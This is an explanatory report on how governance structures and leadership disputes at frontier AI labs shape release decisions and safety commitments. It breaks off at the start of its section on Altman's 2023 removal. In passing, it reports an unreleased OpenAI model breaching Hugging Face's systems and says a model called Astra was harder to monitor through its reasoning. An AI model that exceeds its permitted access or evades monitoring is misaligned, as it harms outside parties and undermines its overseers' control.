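# How governance structures and leadership conflicts at AI labs affect safety commitments and staff decisions

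## Who decides whether an AI model is released

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Each has published safety commitments, which are promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, fund safety work, or pause or withhold a model under stated conditions. Most of these promises began as voluntary. Keeping them can delay a release by months and cost the company a great deal of revenue, so whether a company keeps them depends largely on who inside it can insist on them and what happens when that person meets resistance.

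Labs set out their commitments on the most serious risks in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

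### From test results to release

Suppose that OpenAI has trained a new model, and early tests suggest that it can break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The researchers who run the tests are the first people who can object. They can ask for longer tests or put a warning in their report, but they have no vote on the release. If nobody acts on the warning, a researcher may request a summary of the results and of the internal safety group's recommendation. Any employee may also report a suspected breach of the framework through a company channel. Anthropic has a similar channel and a policy against retaliation, and it recently added a way for staff to ask informally whether something counts as a breach (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher who gets no answer through these channels can still resign or speak publicly, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

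The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the panel's final decision when one is needed. If management ignores the panel, the launch goes ahead. Under OpenAI's framework, the panel cannot "filibuster" and management may decide without it.

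The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and may accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. The chief executive can also hold back a model that the sales staff and investors want released. If the chief executive refuses to change a decision, the board of directors can appoint a replacement. At OpenAI, the board may also reverse a release decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions, call for reports and, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, halt a release. Directors have stronger powers than anyone below them, but they depend on management for test results.

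The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, elects OpenAI's board, and Mark Zuckerberg can decide who sits on Meta's because he holds most of the votes. A controlling owner has no step in the release procedure but can replace the directors if it dislikes their decision. Directors who know this may do what the owner wants without being told.

Other labs' procedures differ, and outsiders cannot always tell what they are. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees that elects most of the directors) must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose. It is less clear who makes the final decision on an ordinary release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme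 on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he could not recall anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires such decisions to go to the board.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied its process to a real model, Astra, that was similar to the imaginary one. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still to come. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for reward, on models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

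OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary published on release day, contains seven points, some of them unflattering. One is that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the previous model. OpenAI did not state in the summary who approved the release or what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. Outsiders could follow the tests and the dates, but not any internal argument over the release.

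Decisions made before a model's release also matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. A model can do damage at any of these stages. The August pause followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Because the model was unreleased, a board that could veto only public releases would have had no decision to block.

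### Who can change the rules

The company that wrote a safety framework can usually amend it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, but management decides, as it does for releases. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

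Many of these amendments are administrative, and some tighten the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But a company that amends its own rules can also respond to a breach by loosening the rule it broke. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse, judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval to six months. It gave a sensible reason, that rushing makes tests worse, but it did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

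Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once promised not to release any model above "medium risk", and that its 2025 rewrite allowed for releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its rules, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's management would judge whether these conditions hold, and the board could reverse its decision.

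Laws have begun to limit this freedom, mainly by requiring disclosure. To meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has committed to bringing material changes in that document before the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight" and to publishing them with reasons within 30 days. Outsiders will therefore learn if a rule is weakened, but they cannot block the change.

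### The legal forms

The power to appoint and dismiss directors depends on a company's legal form, and the labs have used several.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors serve a charitable purpose, and the state attorney general can sue them for abandoning it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a capped-profit company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns, with any surplus going to the nonprofit.

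A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's commercial company became one in October 2025. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It does not specify how much weight each should get.

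Shares with extra votes let people control a company without owning most of it. If founders own 10 of a company's 100 shares and each of theirs carries ten votes, they outvote the other owners 100 to 90. Anthropic went further when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. Its filing provides for five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one is for sale. A special Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, regardless of how much of the company they own.

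A trust that elects directors gives votes to people with no money at stake. In its full design, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five such trustees, who choose four of the company's seven directors.

### Who can sue

In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, members of the public cannot sue a company's directors to enforce its stated public purpose, even if they are its intended beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance that purpose with other interests, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Shareholders suing on behalf of an ordinary corporation face no such minimum, according to Open Casebook, an online legal textbook. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. If that company were listed, shareholders would need only $2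 million worth of shares, which many funds could hold.

A plaintiff who is eligible to sue must still show that a director breached the duty. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested. The corporation must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more, so a prospective plaintiff may have little evidence.

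A Delaware court applied these rules in *Drakes Landing* in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better offer. The court dismissed the suit. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), explains that directors of a PBC need not take the highest price in a sale of control, and that the shareholders had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested.

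The shareholders in that case complained about money and never argued that the board had neglected the public benefit. That is probably typical, since large shareholders mostly bought their shares for the return. The protection also seems to cover both directors who turn down a lucrative launch for safety's sake and directors who approve a risky one after reading the reports.

State officials have had more effect at OpenAI, because it began as a charity and needed their consent to restructure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return. The group considers the most important to be a requirement that the new corporation's directors consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters. Campaigners cannot enforce that requirement themselves and have to persuade an attorney general to do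 it.

### Authority and leverage

The powers described so far are all formal: a vote, a veto, a right to appoint or dismiss. People without these powers can still change a decision if they can make it damaging enough. The best-known example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, though neither had a vote. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

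Investors, computing suppliers and researchers have leverage at a frontier lab because each controls something scarce that it needs. Investors can withhold money from the next round of funding. Labs mostly rent their computing power, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers on that scale have strong bargaining power. The leases also make it harder to argue for delaying a release, because a lab pays for them by selling access to its models. Skilled researchers can quickly find work at rivals, but they have more leverage as a group, since a company can replace one person who resigns over a launch but hardly several hundred. Someone who leaves alone can use publicity, which works best when the company is raising money or facing regulators.

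People with the right to halt a release may also fail to use it, because they learn of the problem too late or are unwilling to accept the consequences of acting. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the board of the commercial company they oversee, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Weighing the evidence

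Companies do not have to publish much about how they decide whether to release a model. The available information comes from five kinds of source, each useful for only some questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with regulators | Votes, share classes and legal rights; false statements carry liability | Lawyers write them to limit that liability, and they rarely cover how anyone used a power |
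| Sworn testimony | Private conversations, under penalty for lying | Memories fade, witnesses have interests, and lawyers choose the questions |
| Internal messages | What people wrote at the time | One side in a dispute often selects them, and phone calls leave no trace |
| Company statements | Dates, test results and the official reason | The company chooses what to disclose, and few outsiders can check it |
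| Reporting from unnamed people | Events that a company would rather not discuss | Readers cannot judge the informant's motive or vantage point |

A filing such as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, is the best source on what a governance structure permits. It is nearly useless for explaining why an executive overruled a colleague, for which a message sent the afternoon it happened is much better evidence.

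Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered the August pause, but it drew on OpenAI's announcement and a briefing by its chief scientist, so it confirms what OpenAI told reporters and is not independent evidence of the pause. Sources also conflict over whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it did so in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to the updated version of *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A dated list of who did which job before and after July would do much to settle the dispute.

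Safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and in April 2025 the company loosened its framework. This sequence does not establish that the change happened because the people who would have stopped it had left. Anthropic, which has different owners and a different board, made a comparable change in February 2026. It stopped promising to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals did. It gave competition as its reason, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Competition could also have led OpenAI to loosen its framework, with or without the departures, and could have caused the departures as well.

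A leadership conflict at a safety-minded company is not necessarily about safety. An independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board, not to concerns about AI safety.

Better evidence that an objection changed a release decision would be a dated plan that changed after someone objected, or a record in which the decision-maker gave the objection as the reason. Such records are rare, and the cases that become public are a skewed sample. Objections that fail are more likely to end in resignations, lawsuits and leaked messages, while a successful one may end in a delayed launch that nobody outside the lab hears about. Counting public disputes therefore tends to make internal dissent look less effective than it is.

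## 2014 to 2021: founders set conditions for selling, staying and leaving

People who start or fund a lab have the most bargaining power before they commit, while they can still refuse to sell, withhold their money or leave. Three disputes between 2014 and 2021 centered on such bargaining. DeepMind's founders set conditions for selling their company to Google, Elon Musk for continuing to fund OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, for staying there. Amodei eventually left with colleagues to found Anthropic.

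### DeepMind's terms of sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly also wanted two promises. The first was an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology, and The Guardian reported that Google agreed to it as part of the purchase. The second was a ban on military use, for which the evidence is thinner. A 2026 commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, treats the ban as a condition of the sale, but neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how broad the ban was, how long it was to last, or what DeepMind could do if Google broke it.

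The public learned of the ethics board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that it existed and cited it as one way the company was leading on ethics. But three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked several times and got one answer on the record. Analytics India Magazine dates DeepMind's ethics board to 2017, though that date may refer to a different body. Nobody outside the company can say whether the original board had the right to stop a project or whether it ever tried to.

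A more visible panel reviewed DeepMind's health division, which handled data on British hospital patients. In July 2018 the panel said DeepMind needed to do more to establish its independence from Google. Google absorbed the division later that year. MIT Technology Review covered the decision in *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*. DeepMind replied that its contracts had not changed and that the hospitals still controlled their patients' data.

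Meanwhile DeepMind's managers were negotiating with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Suleyman, who had moved to Google, already sat on that board, and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join it.

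DeepMind thus kept a form of ethics review, but Google executives did most of it. A separate legal structure could have given DeepMind directors whom Google could not dismiss. By 2021 the founders could still resign, but they had little else to bargain with because they had already sold the company and Google was covering its large losses.

The failed talks were about control. The founders probably wanted it partly for safety, since they had asked for ethical oversight from the beginning. Money probably influenced Google's answer, since *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes the company as eager to earn something from the research it paid for. The reporting relies on people familiar with the matter and includes none of the proposals the two sides exchanged, so it cannot show how much each motive mattered. It also names no product or experiment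 that either ethics board stopped. Google later agreed to let the US Department of War use its models, including for autonomous weapons, which suggests that the founders' condition on military use did not bind the parent company permanently.

### Musk's terms for funding OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. They feared that Hassabis, with Google's money, might gain sole control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. To prevent this, they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit, with Musk as its main donor.

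Altman's first plan for the lab required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI (2024) published, he told Musk that the bylaws would contain this rule and that researchers' contracts would refer to it. The email is evidence of what Altman intended, but it does not establish what the final bylaws contained. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal and that an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit would probably be better.

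By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. Sutskever, who led the research, wrote that building AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted to set up a for-profit company, but they disagreed about who would control it.

#### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. In an email of 13 September 2017, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he proposed a board of seven. He would have the right to appoint four directors, giving him a majority, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 members as investors and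 independent directors joined. With 16 members, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

Another clause in Musk's proposal could have kept his control from fading. The board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept the board small enough for the four to hold a majority. Musk may not have meant to use the rule this way.

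Brockman and Sutskever had at first been open to giving Musk strong control. In late August they talked through their concerns with Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. According to her notes, they could accept Musk having near full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" guarantee that power would be distributed after two or three years, so that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied to Zilis that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start a company.

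#### The refusal

Brockman described one of the meetings to the jury in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He and Sutskever had proposed sharing control. Musk thought silently for several minutes and then said "I decline", according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. Musk stormed around the table, and Brockman feared Musk would hit him. According to another account of the testimony, *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Musk said he would stop funding the nonprofit until the two men quit. Zilis called that night to say it was not over.

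On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed their objections to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but his conduct in the negotiation had persuaded them that it mattered a great deal to him. They cited his insistence on being chief executive of the new company even though he said he hated the job. Musk had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would be much more important than any individual once it was truly on track to AGI.

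In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they could not see why Altman, too, wanted the title of chief executive so much, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that they had been afraid to raise the question of control earlier, and that the prospect of valuable shares within two or three years had made it easier to stay quiet.

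Musk replied nine minutes later that they could do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would no longer fund it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he would be a fool providing free money for their start-up. Brockman remembered nearly the opposite condition from the meeting, where Musk wanted the pair gone before he would pay. Musk may have changed his mind in between. If the accounts conflict, the email deserves more weight, because Brockman was recalling the meeting almost nine years later.

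In October, Zilis spelled out the commitment Musk was seeking, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He wanted two more board seats, a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement restricting them from recruiting colleagues to a new venture. The two men never accepted these terms. Musk stopped his regular donations but kept paying for office space until 2020.

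#### Musk's departure

Over the winter the founders looked for money elsewhere. They considered selling a digital currency to the public in an initial coin offering. Altman discussed it with members of OpenAI's safety team in January 2018 and told Musk that they had "a lot of concerns", including about unintended effects. He planned to ask the whole team for comments the next day. Ten days later Musk refused to support the plan because he expected it to destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that the other founders' thinking had moved the same way. OpenAI dropped the plan. This is one of the few early cases in which management changed course after staff concerned with safety objected, but Musk's stated reason was credibility, and the emails do not show what changed the other founders' minds.

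On 31 January Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". His email named two possible ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, his car company. The next day he endorsed an argument by Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI, that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and fund itself from Tesla's revenue. OpenAI summarises Musk's position as certain failure unless the lab merged into Tesla, though the 31 January email had also named expanding OpenAI as an option. His co-founders refused to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk left the board on 20 February.

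#### Two readings of the quarrel

At the trial, Altman presented the dispute as a refusal to give one man control of AGI. He said Musk had promised to keep control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the co-founders asked what would happen to his control when he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

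Altman also argued that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, not over a principle. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman supported this with an email in which Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering compared with Google unless it changed dramatically. But Musk wrote that email in December 2018, ten months after he resigned. Musk's message of 31 January is better evidence for Altman's point.

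Musk described OpenAI as a charity that its managers took from its donors. According to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, he told the court that he was at first enthusiastic about his co-founders, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 came to believe they were betraying their promise. He began to lose confidence during the 2017 talks. He had given about $38 million, far less than the $1 billion he first pledged but more than anyone else, and he thought his share of a for-profit company should reflect that.

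Brockman's private journal contains evidence for both sides. In November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk to tell people, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers treated such lines as proof of concealment. OpenAI replied with the surrounding passages, in which Brockman decided he could not say he was committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they converted it three months later. The fuller text supports OpenAI's claim that he and Sutskever declined to make a false promise, but it fits less well with the company's statement that their preference for a for-profit "was not a secret".

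Sutskever also helped OpenAI's defence by testifying that Musk had negotiated no special promises when he funded the nonprofit, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The jury never ruled on that question because it found that Musk had sued too late.

The founders were arguing over control. The emails are good evidence of this because the founders wrote them years before anyone sued, although OpenAI and the litigants selected the emails for their own purposes. Nobody in them argues about tests or safeguards, but Brockman and Sutskever saw control as a safety issue because they were trying to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". By September they also doubted both Musk's and Altman's motives. No email can show what Musk would have done with control.

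### The Charter and the capped return

After Musk left, OpenAI had neither his money nor an agreed structure for raising more. It published a charter in April 2018 and set up a new kind of company in March 2019. Altman sent Musk a draft of each. Musk answered "Sounds fine" to the charter. When he replied about the company, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

In the Charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity, promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers, and said it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. OpenAI also feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a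 better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. People at OpenAI came to call this the merge-and-assist clause.

To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival was close to building AGI, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. The Charter didn't say who would decide, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI, which OpenAI argued was necessary to have any influence over how AGI affected society. This commitment worked against the promise, because a lab that believes it must lead always has a reason to doubt that a rival deserves its help.

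The first investors in OpenAI LP, as the capped-profit company was called, could receive at most 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million, for example, could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it, but if it came to $5 billion, $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit therefore gained from the arrangement only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies ever.

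OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, but a lower multiple on a larger investment can still allow a larger payout. A hypothetical investor who put in $1 billion with a cap of 20 times could receive $20 billion before the nonprofit received anything from that stake.

The rules on control, not the return cap, were the safeguards against the company releasing a dangerous model. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the structure also let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

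The board had eight members at the time, including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for the company. The other five included the investor Reid Hoffman, who had also put money into the first round. The rule on conflicts covered votes by people in Hoffman's position, but it did not address the company's need for further investment. In the email with the draft, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was already discussing a multibillion-dollar deal with another investor.

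### Amodei's conditions for staying at OpenAI

By the time Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI in July 2019, Dario Amodei had spent more than a year bargaining with Altman. Amodei had trained in biophysics and worked on AI at Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016, and he led the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela managed engineering teams and recruiting. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board.

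Three sources describe what Amodei asked for. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and people close to the companies' leaders, for a 2026 Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. TheZvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the account of the Microsoft deal from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025 about Amodei's demands.

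| When | What Amodei reportedly asked for | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | That Brockman and Sutskever not be in charge | Altman agreed | Interviews, in To Vima |
| 2019, before the Microsoft deal | A ranked list of safety demands, with the merge-and-assist clause first | Altman agreed to the first | Amodei's recollection, in TheZvi |
| 2019 | Promotion to vice president of research | Altman agreed; Amodei undertook not to denigrate colleagues' projects | Altman's email to the board, in To Vima |
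| Late 2020 | To report directly to the board and not to work with Brockman | No agreement; Amodei left | Interviews, in To Vima |
| Undated | To run all research and have Brockman fired | Altman neither accepted nor refused | Sutskever's 2023 memo, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* |

#### A quarrel about people

In 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of OpenAI's 60 employees then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn he heard Brockman suggest that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting.

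When Altman took over leadership after Musk left, he and Amodei agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as managers. Amodei would stay if Altman promised that the two men would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Amodei soon learned from Brockman that Altman had also told the two men they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job, which Amodei thought conflicted with the promise Altman had made to him.

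They next fought over whether Brockman could join the work on language models, which Dario Amodei opposed. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down as its head rather than have Brockman on it. Altman and Brockman gave way. None of the objections in Hagey and Jin's account of this episode concerned safety. One was that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, and Radford was mortified when Dario Amodei said so at a staff meeting.

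#### The merge-and-assist clause

Amodei's demand before the Microsoft deal was different because it concerned a published safety commitment. His top demand was to preserve the charter's merge-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not remember this.

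If the provision was as Amodei described it, it weakened the promise without quite cancelling it. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a rival, which it could still have done by sharing research or staff. In the 2019 announcement, however, OpenAI went further, saying it was willing to merge with such a rival even if its investors then got nothing. The provision would have given Microsoft, an investor, a veto over that merger. The contract itself would settle what the provision allowed. For now, the account comes mainly from Amodei, supported by his notes, which Tech Brew mentions in its summary of the article.

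#### The final break

According to Hagey and Jin, some months after his promotion, Altman called Dario and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. When they denied it, Altman said another executive had told him so. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The New Yorker reports that Dario Amodei's notes also describe a tense meeting to which Altman summoned the pair. The two articles may not be independent here, since Dario Amodei or people close to him could be the source for both.

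In late 2020, a group formed around Amodei to start a new company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board could have served safety, because a head of research could then warn the directors about a model without going through the chief executive. It would also have taken OpenAI's research out of Altman's control and placed it under a board whose members had included Amodei's brother-in-law.

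In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted two kinds of AI company. Market companies hoped to do good by selling useful products, and he counted OpenAI among them. A public-good company would do safety research and address AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, paid access to its models, a few months earlier. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December, and the Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees left around that time.

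#### How far the accounts agree

Amodei has since said that he left OpenAI because he no longer believed the leadership was sincere, not over technical disagreements, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*. He had led the GPT-3 project, but others at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. He told Bloomberg in June 2026 that there was no point in arguing with someone "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (quoted in Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have*, 2026). Press accounts often emphasize safety as his reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, writes that he left partly because he thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on it.

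Sutskever's account is the least flattering to Amodei and the weakest evidence. It comes from a 2023 memo he wrote arguing for Altman's dismissal. When a lawyer read him a passage that faulted Altman for taking no firm position on Amodei's wish to run all research and have Brockman fired, Sutskever confirmed that this had been his complaint. Asked whether the conditions were fair, he said, "I don't have precise enough knowledge of Dario's conditions", but added that his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

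That sworn answer is good evidence of Sutskever's opinion, but not of the terms Amodei set. Sutskever was at OpenAI throughout and may have seen some of the dispute himself. But much of the memo was hearsay from Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not say where he had learned of this demand. He also had a stake in the dispute, because as chief scientist he would presumably have lost authority if Amodei had taken over all research. Hagey and Jin also report that Amodei wanted Brockman out of his way, but in their account Amodei refused to work with Brockman and did not ask for his dismissal.

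The dispute involved safety, control and personal trust, and the sources do not clearly show which mattered most. Most of the known conditions were about authority: who managed whom, who reported to whom, and which projects Brockman could join. Only the list drawn up before the Microsoft deal dealt directly with safety commitments, and only its first item is public. Amodei's complaint that others controlled safety studies and releases concerned both authority and safety, since a researcher without authority over a release can do little about its risks. But the people who now describe the quarrel run competing companies, and each benefits if the other seems dishonest or hungry for power. A copy of Amodei's full list, with Altman's replies, would be better evidence than any of their interviews.

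The effects on safety practice at OpenAI are also hard to trace. None of the accounts identifies a release that Amodei's conditions delayed or changed, and GPT-3 was already out when he resigned. With his departure, OpenAI lost the executive who had fought for the merge-and-assist clause, along with colleagues who shared his concerns. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021 and later designed its governance structure. The company became a new rival to OpenAI in the kind of race that the Charter had warned about. In February 2026 Amodei acknowledged in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic, too, struggled to balance safety against commercial pressure, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

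## 2022 to 2023: the removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

After Dario Amodei's group left, OpenAI kept its 2019 structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later, the board agreed to rehire him. The best evidence about the directors' reasons is sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury heard in the spring of 2026. Some of the witnesses worked for Musk or ran companies that compete with OpenAI, but OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

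### Three disputed releases

The outside directors came to distrust Altman partly because of how OpenAI handled three releases. In two cases, they learned what had happened only afterwards. The third concerned what Altman had told a colleague about a safety check.

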